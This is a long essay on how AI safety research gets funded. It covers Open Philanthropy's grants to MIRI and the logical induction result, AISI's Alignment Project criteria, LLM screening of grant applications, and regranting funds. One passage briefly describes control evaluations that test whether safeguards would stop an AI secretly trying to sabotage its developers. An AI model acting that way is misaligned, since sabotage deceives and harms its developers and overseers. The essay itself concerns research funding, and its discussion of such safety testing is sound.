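MIRI had a published agenda and a reason for each problem on it, so its work was framework-driven. Soares believed people were unlikely to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. To find what was missing, MIRI's researchers imagined designing a safe system with unrealistic resources, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and worked on the obstacles that would remain.

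The reviewers brought standards from their own fields. One objected that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* was hopelessly slow because it ran in doubly exponential time. Soares replied that no computer could run the existing ideal methods at all, so he considered a computable algorithm progress, even a doubly exponential one. One advisor preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to overestimate how well actions will turn out. Soares agreed this was good work but thought other machine-learning researchers would do it anyway.

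Another reviewer asked why the properties defined in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones to focus on. Researchers ought to be able to answer that about their agenda, and MIRI's agenda was weakest on this point. Soares admitted that MIRI chose its problems by mathematical intuition, which he found very hard to pass on. *Logical Induction*, a later paper, also concedes that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. So the work looked exploratory from outside, and to some extent it was, because MIRI knew which gaps it wanted to fill but was still working out the concepts it would need.

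A framework helps an applicant only if reviewers share it or can at least use it to tell success from failure. Many reviewers would agree with the hypothetical debate team that it is worth proving theorems about a limit on the judge's error rate. MIRI's reviewers did not accept the reasons behind its theorems, so they judged the theorems mostly by how hard they were to prove and how useful they looked for present-day systems.

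Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had warned against judging research by its difficulty. He wrote that ideas that can make AI safe will probably have very simple cores, and that anyone who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think they could have found them too. Soares said that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* took less than a week. He thought the impressive step was seeing that a good reasoner needs two abilities and that the obvious methods for achieving them conflict. The review form had no good way to measure that kind of insight. But Yudkowsky's point alone doesn't help a funder identify good ideas, because plenty of worthless ideas are simple too.

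One advisor came close to seeing the promise MIRI saw in its research. He was not optimistic about *Inductive Coherence*, but he thought it was perhaps more interesting that MIRI had two notions of good reasoning and was struggling to reconcile them. He could imagine that leading to something he would be more excited about.

### What logical induction is

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the rules of probability, a statement must be at least as likely as anything it follows from, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But for someone who hasn't calculated the digit, the sensible probability that it is a 7 is 10%.

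Each of the two poorly reviewed papers had solved part of this problem. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method for respecting logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims add up to no more than 1 even before either claim is settled. *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a method for learning from patterns, such as how often each digit has appeared so far. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derived both abilities, and many others, from a single condition.

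"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents 30% confidence that the statement is true. The reasoner updates the prices every day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders try to profit from bad prices using any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning the time needed each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

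Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for a share in "this digit of π is a 7", for one distant digit after another. A trader who sells a share each time pays out $1 in about one case in ten, and so makes 20 cents per share on average. These profits would grow forever, so if there is no quick way to predict the digits, a logical inductor's prices must settle near 10 cents.

Logical relationships work similarly. Suppose the market charges 60 cents for "the program's output is 0" and 70 cents for "the program's output is 1". A trader who sells both collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1. If the market made this mistake repeatedly, the trader could earn without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to learn to avoid it, even for programs that nobody has finished running.

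Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this condition, but they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that might be. It also doesn't pick out the questions worth thinking about.

When it announced the first grant, MIRI (2016) said it was more confident than the reviewers that the two earlier papers were steps in the right direction, because they had led directly to logical induction. Open Philanthropy already knew about logical induction but was unsure how impressive the result was until MIRI wrote it up.

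### Dewey's essay and the second grant

Dewey set out his own views in a 2017 essay. He thought the best case for MIRI's research was as basic science. He argued that if developers don't understand how an advanced AI system should reason, they will probably make many mistakes in designing it, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. He also argued that research driven by a sense of fundamental confusion has often produced discoveries nobody could have predicted, such as those of Einstein and Turing.

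He had three doubts about the research. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete formal theory of reasoning to design or repair an actual AI system. MIRI's approach had also convinced fewer AI researchers than he would have expected if it were very promising. Because of these two doubts, he gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming it matured and little other alignment work took place. His third doubt was that training systems to reason in ways people approve of looked more promising and might leave little for MIRI's theory to add, which lowered his estimate to about 10%.

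Soares answered that some design choices look small but are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security flaws as a result. He hoped that better theory would help developers avoid similar mistakes in AI.

Even at 10%, Dewey was keen to fund some of the research because other funders would probably neglect it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to make steady progress, and that the work should continue at a level that would let people find out whether it mattered more than it seemed to.

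His second doubt depended on how much weight to give a lack of supporters. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, and he blamed their indifference on social barriers and poor communication. AI researchers could have been indifferent to the rest of MIRI's work for the same reasons. But he trusted a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously and thought well of it, and he had no similar testimony from AI researchers about the other work.

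Open Philanthropy later received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The researcher was widely regarded as outstanding in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors shared that view. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016.

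Open Philanthropy's advisors were still sceptical on balance, but the organisation now found it much easier to defend the claim that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement. It said that without MIRI's earlier record, it would not normally make such a grant based on one review.

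The favourable reviewer's influence resembled that of a golden ticket, except that the staff still made the decision. If MIRI was right that most reviewers would dislike its work regardless of quality, then Open Philanthropy was right to give one favourable review more weight than several unfavourable ones. How much more weight depends on how many experts it consulted before finding an enthusiast. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of liking weak work, a group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one who does.

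Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. Shulman won and had the money sent to MIRI.

### Later grants and MIRI's change of mind

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) by Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy directed. A year later Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750, although Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists only $6,243,750. Using the lower figure, the four grants total about $13 million.

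These later grants don't show that agent foundations research had proved valuable, because they were for general support and MIRI had by then widened its research. For both grants, Open Philanthropy said that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy were now its top priority, because it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time. In June MIRI (2024) said it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team. It called the team's work "stellar", but Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the work, had come to doubt that this kind of research would produce significant results soon enough.

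The researchers planned to continue independently. In August, one of them, posting as abramdemski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. He had spent much of the first half of the year on MIRI's decision process and then on applying for grants and jobs. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on MIRI's (2024) newsletter who was trying to help the team reported that a new umbrella organisation had raised only a little money for several former members. It looked as though each of them would have to apply separately, which is hard for anyone whose work takes long to explain.

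In 2026, halfway through the 20 years that Open Philanthropy's advisors had in mind, the leading AI systems are built with deep learning, the case in which the advisors thought agent foundations least likely to help. The same commenter had argued for continuing the research so that it would be ready if AI systems could soon speed it up. That hope depends on whether such systems can help choose the right definitions as well as prove theorems about the definitions people give them.

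### Was it a premature rejection?

Open Philanthropy never fully rejected MIRI. MIRI already had the logical induction result, so the smaller first grant did not prevent that discovery. But for a year MIRI had less money for hiring, and nobody can say what four to six more researchers would have found.

The reviewers seem to have been too pessimistic about MIRI's progress. Two papers they thought unimportant led within months to a result that a leading researcher admired. But the reviewers were judging the papers as written, and most of the value lay in a connection between them that neither paper made obvious.

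Their doubts about relevance have held up better. The advisors warned in 2016 that MIRI's research was unlikely to help if advanced AI came soon, and MIRI's own leaders later lost hope in it partly because AI was advancing so quickly. But the advisors preferred safety research based on machine learning, while MIRI's leaders had given up on anyone solving the problem in time and wanted governments to halt AI development. The leaders' change of mind therefore only partly supports the original reviewers.

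Open Philanthropy's handling of the case was closest to staged funding, since it made a small grant and then a larger one once it could inspect a finished result. "Premature rejection" is therefore the wrong description, and "sound scepticism" fits only the doubts about relevance. Open Philanthropy learned from the result that MIRI could do good mathematics. It learned much less about whether the mathematics would make AI safer, and in 2020 it was still weighing much the same pros and cons.

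## The Alignment Project: an open call with fixed criteria

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, received about 800 applications for a single round of grants in 2025. Daniel Dewey, working for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. At that rate, one person would need more than 40 years to get through AISI's applications. AISI had applicants fill in a short form, judged every form by the same five criteria, and looked closely only at the proposals that passed.

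AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later, and by February 2026 the total was £27 million. Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million.

AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two goals for the fund. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and the other is to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI lists research questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and also invites projects that serve either goal but aren't on the list. It told applicants it had no preference between theory and experiment.

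### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants first submitted an expression of interest. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, they had 500 words to describe the problem, why it mattered, how they would solve it and what was new about their approach. They had another 500 words for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier work. The deadline was 10 September, and AISI planned to announce the results a week later.

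AISI's research sponsors, the experts who would later advise the shortlisted applicants, judged these forms on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI's public list of answers to applicants, says an application had to pass all five criteria to succeed. In a later answer, AISI described the assessment as holistic and said the proposals most likely to be shortlisted were those that clearly showed relevance, feasibility and practical impact while also being sound and novel. The two answers aren't quite consistent, but neither suggests that a strong idea could make up for a missing plan.

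Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with a sponsor's help. The sponsor could suggest changes to the scope, objectives, methods and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposal, and the fund's other backers could also score it by their own criteria.

The call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most 13% of applications reached the second stage, but 59% of those received grants. Assuming exactly 800 applications, 699 of the 740 rejections (about 94%) came at the first stage, before anyone had helped the applicants shape their ideas.

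AISI said it would shortlist proposals by their "likelihood of funding success". This sensibly avoids wasting applicants' time, but it gives the sponsors' help to the people who need it least. A sponsor might do more for a promising idea that needs reshaping than for a proposal that is nearly ready. A fund could send its most developed proposals straight to the panel and have the sponsors spend some of their time on unfinished ones.

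AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", whereas a golden ticket relies on such advocacy. After four weeks of conversation, the sponsor probably understands an unusual proposal better than anyone else at the fund, but may also have grown attached to it. Keeping sponsors out of the decision protects other applicants, but the panel then has to learn from the written proposal everything the sponsor learned in conversation, which is harder when the idea is difficult to explain.

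Rejected applicants got no individual feedback, though AISI said they could revise their proposals and try again in a later round. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the UK government promised a second round that summer. By August, AISI had posted a notice on the fund's web page, *The Alignment Project*, saying it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This left applicants rejected in September 2025 with no date for reapplying.

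### Payment by milestone

The fund pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee submits a report on agreed milestones. In exceptional cases, it may make one payment in advance. Grantees typically have a monthly call with their sponsor, and at the end of the project AISI checks whether they have met all the agreed outcomes. If a project can't be completed, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back "unless valid reasons are provided".

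These terms could be lenient or strict in practice. Under the guidance, payment depends on submitting a report, which a grantee can use to explain why a milestone no longer makes sense. AISI also agrees the reporting schedule with each applicant during the sponsor stage, so a sympathetic sponsor could help write milestones that leave room for a change of direction. But it is unclear from the published terms whether "the concept turned out to be confused" is a valid reason for stopping. The hypothetical mathematician who wants to define a "goal" would have to ask before signing, because that is one of the results she expects.

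Howard Hughes investigators, by contrast, can move their money to a new question without asking anyone.

### How the two invented proposals would score

The table applies AISI's criteria to the mathematician's proposal and the debate team's. AISI has assessed neither, and another reviewer could reasonably disagree with some of the verdicts.

| Criterion | What AISI looks for | Debate team | Mathematician |
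|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's goals | Pass: the theorem would show when an oversight method can be trusted | Doubtful: the link to safety is indirect, and the problem itself is still unclear |
| Feasibility | Defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, with a realistic schedule | Pass: it has a theorem, two lemmas and a fallback result | Fail: she can't say which definition will survive, or whether any will |
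| Innovation | An original approach that goes beyond incremental improvement | Doubtful: it may look like one more result in an existing line of theory | Pass: she questions a concept that many researchers take for granted |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a way for others to use them | Pass: a proof would tell developers how reliable a judge has to be | Fail: she may only be able to tell people to stop using a word |
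| Team | Expertise, a track record and a justified budget | Pass: earlier grants have given it a record | Doubtful: she is qualified but has published little on this question |

The debate team would also benefit from the preferences of the fund's advisers. In statements that AISI published, two of the seven advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise the Alignment Project for seeking provable guarantees. The team would have fit awkwardly on Open Philanthropy's list, so its chances depend heavily on how well its work matches a funder's agenda.

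Some invented probabilities show how much the requirement to pass every criterion matters. Suppose the debate team's chances of passing, in the table's order, are 95%, 85%, 70%, 85% and 90%. If the five judgements are independent, the team's chance of passing all five criteria is the product, 43%. If the mathematician's chances are 60%, 25%, 90%, 30% and 60%, her overall chance is 2.4%. If her idea were original enough to be certain to pass on innovation, that would rise only to 2.7%. Rewriting her plan to raise her chances on feasibility and actionability to 75% and 70% would instead give her a 17% chance overall.

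The judgements wouldn't be independent, because a reviewer who thinks her proposal lacks clear outputs will probably fail her on both feasibility and actionability. That makes the true figure higher than 2.4%, but it would be only about 8% even if she passed on actionability whenever she passed on feasibility. She still gains much more from a better plan than from a more original idea.

AISI gave innovation its own criterion and asked for work that goes beyond small improvements. In the Harvard experiment on novelty, by contrast, reviewers gave each proposal a single score for impact. A separate criterion might make reviewers less likely to mark down unfamiliar work, though AISI hasn't published scores that would show whether it did. But three of the other criteria require some form of clarity: a well-defined problem, defined objectives and expected outcomes, and tangible outputs. The call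 therefore favours new ideas that are already well framed.

The mathematician could frame her proposal better without pretending to know the answer. She could promise a set of cases that any definition of a goal should handle, a comparison of three existing definitions on those cases, and a paper explaining which ones handle them or why none does. AISI accepts research papers as deliverables, and its guidance doesn't rule out a negative result. A reviewer could check her progress against this plan. But it would commit her to a method, and she may discover in the second month that the cases rest on the same confusion she is trying to remove.

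She would also face a practical obstacle, because the lead applicant needed an employment contract with an eligible organisation. AISI said it might match independent researchers with a host, but it told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field.

### What the first awards suggest

In its announcement, AISI describes three of the 60 projects to illustrate the range. These three resemble the debate team's proposal more than the mathematician's.

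LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero is also building a way to track how trustworthy the system's training data is. The project is ambitious, but LawZero already has a design. (Bengio is also one of the fund's expert advisers. AISI's published rules say that it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards.)

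Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new method for training AI models. The usual methods make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on, whereas theirs is designed to follow a known probability distribution. They plan to test whether it works at a meaningful scale and whether they can use it to steer training towards safer solutions, and they know what they will measure in each case.

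The third project is the most open-ended. The economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues want to apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. In one part, they study what happens when developers can decide what an AI remembers and forgets, which nobody can do with a human employee. They may need new concepts for this, but they start from established theory, so the project is mostly framework-driven, with some exploratory work.

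None of the three projects starts mainly from a confusion about a concept. But three projects are weak evidence about the other 57, and public announcements tend to feature work that is easy to explain. The descriptions also date from after the sponsor stage, when applicants had spent weeks sharpening their plans and theories of change. A project that began as a hunch could look framework-driven by then. A better test would compare the successful applicants' first forms with their final proposals.

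### Other calls that ask for a plan

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months through its 2025 technical AI safety request for proposals (TAIS RFP). *TAIS RFP* (2025) set separate requirements for each of its 21 research areas instead of general criteria. For control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would stop an AI that was secretly trying to sabotage its developers, applicants had to specify a set of realistic tasks, the safeguards, and a team that would play the saboteur. Open Philanthropy had thus done much of the framing before applicants started writing.

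Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three, including conceptual clarity about AI risk, the area closest to the mathematician's question. It was willing to consider research in that area on how to identify agents, and on whether and how an AI represents goals separately from beliefs. Applicants needed a strong record of progress in "philosophically challenging domains", and Open Philanthropy preferred proposals that connected the theory to experiments.

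It explained that this kind of research had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

A high bar does little to make up for evaluators' lack of expertise. If they can't tell which applications are valuable, valuable ideas will make up the same share of grants as of applications, however high the bar is. Raising it then saves money but doesn't improve the selection. A high bar can still help if it is based on something evaluators can judge, such as an applicant's record, but that favours people who have already had the chance to build one.

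Open Philanthropy had a better way to help applicants with "moonshots", which also faced a high bar. It expected to consider planning grants, a form of staged funding that would give an applicant three or six months to develop a proposal, consult advisers, look for partners and occasionally run a small pilot. The guide didn't offer these grants to people working on the nature of goals and agency, who could have used them just as well. The Alignment Project's sponsor stage lasted four weeks and was open only to applicants who had made the first cut.

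Open Philanthropy was also more forgiving at the first stage. It closed the call to new applicants in April but kept the form open for three more months, mainly for people it had asked to revise and resubmit. An applicant whose first 300 words were unclear could therefore get a second chance in the same round.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate for everyone's benefit, is blunter about unclear proposals. It tells applicants in its *Proposal Writing Guidelines* that it can't evaluate a description that is "too high-level or vague", and it expects a concrete plan even in the short first application. It also recommends the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions from a former head of the US defence research agency DARPA. One of the questions is how the applicant will test for success midway and at the end.

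This advice is reasonable, and an exploratory proposal can still be precise. A proposal to "think about what goals are" is vague, but one that presents two definitions of a goal and a simple trained system on which they disagree is precise, even if the researcher doesn't know what will follow. The vague version would fare much worse under the foundation's guidelines. The guidelines are more difficult for a researcher with several loosely connected ideas. The foundation tends to reject proposals that combine such ideas and recommends separate applications, but in early conceptual work a researcher may not yet know whether two puzzles are connected.

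### Why funders use rules like these

One reason is the amount of reading. If all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project had used their full word limits, their descriptions, timelines and budget notes would have totalled 960,000 words. At half an hour per application, reviewing them would have taken 400 hours, or a full working week for ten people, and AISI's schedule allowed only a week. Reviewers working at that speed need to know what to look for and have little time to work out what a confusing proposal might become.

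Other funders face similar pressure. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, aims to at least halve its grant processing time by 2031. UKRI (2026) announced eight measures in September, partly because some of its calls attract so many applications that few succeed. Salmon (2026) explains in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that people have partly blamed AI for making applications easier to write, but tighter budgets have also left researchers competing for fewer opportunities.

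UKRI plans to test having its own staff reject some applications before expert review. It will also make more use of limits on how many applications a university can submit. Salmon reports a warning from an earlier review that such limits shift selection to universities, which may be less experienced at it. The limits would also add a stage at which an unfinished idea could be rejected before the funder saw it. AISI let institutions submit any number of distinct applications.

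Fixed criteria can also make a competition fairer. The Alignment Project was meant to attract people from fields with no history of alignment work, who wouldn't know anyone at AISI or what its staff found interesting. AISI published its criteria and held an open webinar. When answering an applicant individually might have given them an advantage, AISI put a general answer in the public document instead. An exploratory applicant without connections may prefer this to having to meet the right grantmaker.

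Public funders also have to justify their decisions to people who didn't take part in them. Written criteria let an auditor check whether the fund followed its own rules, and milestones show what the money paid for. But AISI didn't tell rejected applicants which criterion they had failed, so they couldn't do the same check. Naming the failed criterion would take a reviewer a few seconds. AISI could then publish how many proposals passed on innovation but failed on feasibility or actionability, which would be direct evidence of how many original but poorly framed ideas the call turned away.

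Trattner and LaRosa argue that a series of defensible decisions on single applications can leave an important area permanently unable to compete. They propose small preparation grants for researchers who know their question but lack data or partners. Funders would judge these grants by how much uncertainty the work resolves. This test suits the mathematician even better, since reducing uncertainty is most of what she offers.

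### When AI makes the first cut

In June 2026 CRANE, a UK network of cybersecurity researchers, opened a UKRI-funded call for small pilot projects. It had about £580,000 to award, in grants of up to £50,000 for up to nine months. CRANE (2026) welcomed "speculative and adventurous" proposals but also asked for a focused, deliverable project and made deliverability one of seven criteria. The Alignment Project similarly invited applicants to take risks while requiring a clear plan.

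CRANE let applicants for its largest grants submit up to 4,000 words, more than three times what the Alignment Project's first form allowed. It warned that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, but said reviewers would remain accountable for their reviews and a panel would make the final ranking. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications before any human read them, so no reviewer was accountable for those rejections.

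CRANE had also gone further with AI than its funder, UKRI, planned to. Two weeks before the news broke, UKRI had promised to keep human judgement central to every decision. It intended to start by testing AI on past applications and comparing its conclusions with people's decisions. After academics protested, CRANE agreed to review every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

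The best available evidence on such screening comes from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, which tested six openly available models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with varied instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores. The table shows how closely its rankings matched people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

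| Comparison | Outside reviewers | Funding panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the experts' average score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Model with a single expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One expert with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model did nearly as well as a human reviewer at predicting what another reviewer would say, mainly because reviewers agreed with each other so little. It was much worse at predicting what panel members would say. The study concludes that the models are too weak to replace experts on the final panel but might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection.

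A correlation of 0.26 is a weak basis for rejecting half the proposals, though. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, removing the half that the model scores lowest would remove nearly a third of the proposals that reviewers would have put in their top tenth, compared with half if the choice were random. Removing only the lowest-scoring tenth would lose about 4% of those top proposals, but it would save much less reading.

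These are small models, far behind the best available in late 2026, and a stronger model might agree with reviewers more closely. CRANE may also have used a different kind of tool. But closer agreement wouldn't show how AI treats exploratory proposals, because the study's correlations cover all applications together. If strange projects were rare, a model could match reviewers badly on them and the overall figure would hardly change. If UKRI's trial on past applications counts every departure from the original decision as a mistake, it will penalise an AI for supporting a good idea that reviewers wrongly turned down.

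CRANE's reassessment could supply some of the missing evidence if people now read the applications that the AI rejected. CRANE could then report how many of them deserved funding, and whether the AI rejected a larger share of the speculative proposals CRANE had invited than of the others.

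## Funds that leave the decision to individual grantmakers

The Alignment Project judged every applicant by the same five criteria. Several smaller funders of AI safety work rely more on the judgment of individuals, though they give each person very different amounts of power. At the Long-Term Future Fund, the managers vote. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each recommender directs a share of the money, and on the website Manifund, one person can decide on a grant alone.

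### Managers who score and vote

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund also run a sister fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. The other managers can then read both and add their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average score passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers check legal questions. The Long-Term Future Fund uses the same scale, and its threshold, once between 2 and 2.5, rose to 2.9.

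The scale goes below zero because a bad grant can do harm, for example by speeding up AI progress or making a dangerous system look safe. This also gives critics a lot of weight. At a threshold of 2.9, four managers must give +5 to outvote one who gives −5. Subtracting 5 from the hypothetical mathematician's scores of 9, 9 and 3 gives 4, 4 and −2, an average of 2, so she loses here too. The debate team would average 2.5, which is borderline.

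The ARM Fund's managers look for a clear theory of change and a good track record, but they will fund work they think is valuable enough even if the case for its impact is "more vague". They also consider a grant's information value, meaning what it could teach funders about an unfamiliar kind of work. They give the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. They first funded him when other funders were sceptical of such videos, partly to find out whether the videos could work.

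The written assessment could help an exploratory applicant a lot, because someone who has taken the time to understand her idea explains it to the other managers. But they read it before they score, and Lane and colleagues found that reviewers lowered their scores after seeing lower ones. An unimpressed investigator may therefore lead the other managers to score her proposal lower too.

### Recommenders who each steer a share

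The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Oliver Habryka, who helped build its process, describes it in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Chen. Each recommender reads the applications and states how much they would value each extra dollar to each organisation. These values determine the order in which the recommender would spend any given sum. The funder then decides how much money each recommender can direct, and software simulates the resulting grants. The funder commits money only after seeing the simulation, and can still pull out.

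Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $50,000. Ana values the mathematician's first $50,000 at 10 points per dollar, the debate team's $100,000 at 7, and a second $50,000 for the mathematician at 4. Ben values the debate team at 7 and the mathematician at 0. Ana's share goes to the mathematician and Ben's to the debate team. A funder who averaged their values would have given the debate team the full $100,000, since the debate team averages 7 and the mathematician's first $50,000 averages 5. If the funder doubles both shares and spends Ben's first, Ben's share pays for the whole debate project, so Ana's second $50,000 also goes to the mathematician.

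So a recommender who dislikes a proposal can't cancel out one who likes it. This makes the process like a golden ticket with a budget. But a recommender can game it. For example, Ben could hide his enthusiasm for the debate team in the hope that Ana will pay for it. Habryka thinks the funder should go last, partly to catch this.

The annual main round distributes roughly $20 million. Between rounds, people called speculation grantors can make faster awards, and the fund later evaluates how well they chose. Chen gives $50,000 as an example of what a good project might get this way. The fund's grants are unrestricted, so a recipient can change her question without asking permission. But an applicant who fails to get a speculation grant can't enter the main round, so she needs an early supporter. The fund mostly deals with organisations, so she might also need one to receive the money for her.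 Chen says several people had asked Manifund to do this.

Habryka and Chen both find the application needlessly complicated and see no reason for every recommender to read every application. Specialised readers would probably help the mathematician, since few general readers can judge her counterexamples. Habryka also complains that the fund's managers blocked speculation grants to advocacy groups in 2026, after about 25 organisations had been told to expect money. Those grants weren't for research, but the case shows that a fund's managers can narrow its grantmakers' discretion without warning.

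Habryka's criticisms are partly those of a competitor, because his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, later launched its own version. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the new platform's first round of grants has already been decided. Funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to what they are giving that round. The platform takes applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and evaluators can also recommend people who never applied, which could help someone who can't turn a confusion into a convincing application. But evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders allocate to them, so they have a reason to back projects that are easy to explain to funders.

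### One person with a budget

Manifund gives chosen people, called regrantors, a budget to award as they see fit. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants totaling $5.1 million. In the funding cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, 14 regrantors made 146 grants and spent about $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. The average grant was about $14,000, but half were for roughly $6,500 or less. Regrantors often pool their money, so a project's total funding can be much larger.

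Two of the larger projects were conceptual. Three regrantors gave a total of $80,000 for research on acausal interactions, which are situations where agents who can't communicate still take each other's likely choices into account. The largest contributor, Thomas Larsen, wrote that the team seemed to include some of the clearest thinkers on the subject. He had also asked several people he trusted for references, which were "universally positive". Larsen also gave $40,000 to "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". Together the two projects got about 6% of the money in that cycle.

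The biggest recipient was Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI and received $365,000 from five regrantors. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000, had asked the group to apply and described its theory of change as high-level strategic thinking. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 because Forethought's work had led him to research areas he hadn't previously considered. That is a good reason to fund exploratory work, but a reviewer who checked only whether Forethought delivered what it promised could easily miss it.

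Larsen's reasons for the acausal grant are mostly about the people, and he relied on others to vouch for them. This is understandable, because hardly anyone can evaluate such work from a written plan. It also means the mathematician's chances depend on whether a regrantor knows someone who knows her.

### What ARPA-E shows about overruling reviewers

The best evidence on individual discretion comes from ARPA-E, the US energy research agency. Projects that its staff chose despite low review scores did as well as the rest in the short term.

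ARPA-E hires technical experts as programme directors for three years. Each director designs a programme around a technical target and invites proposals. Outside experts first review short concept papers, and the agency encourages some applicants to submit full proposals. New reviewers then score the full proposals on impact, technical merit, qualifications and management. The director recommends which projects to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney point out that directors leave after a few years and so have no career reason to build a record of safe choices. Directors were more likely to pick proposals that reviewers had called "creative".

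The low-scoring projects that ARPA-E's directors funded did no worse than the others. This is encouraging, because they should have done worse if review scores predicted performance and the directors had no special insight. But Wang describes a case in which projects below the usual cut-off also did fairly well, without anyone picking them for their promise. In 2009 a US economic stimulus let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 grants that its ranking would have rejected. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the cut-off. ARPA-E's directors may have had good judgement, or the scores may have been poor at separating decent projects. As Wang notes, the ARPA-E study doesn't compare the directors' choices with another rule that spends the same budget.

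ARPA-E's projects were also less exploratory than the mathematician's. One early programme's target was electric vehicle batteries at $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. Applicants could propose strange or risky methods as long as they were feasible, but the goal was clear. The study therefore supports letting an expert back an unusual route to a known goal, but provides much less evidence about backing someone who is still looking for the goal.

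### The dispute over written criteria

Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, made the main criticism of AI safety grantmaking in 2025. He argued that the major funders use few written criteria and don't tell applicants how they weigh the ones they have. He also checked the backgrounds of staff at five funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. He argued that grantmakers can't easily learn on the job either, because they rarely find out which grants reduced the risk of catastrophe.

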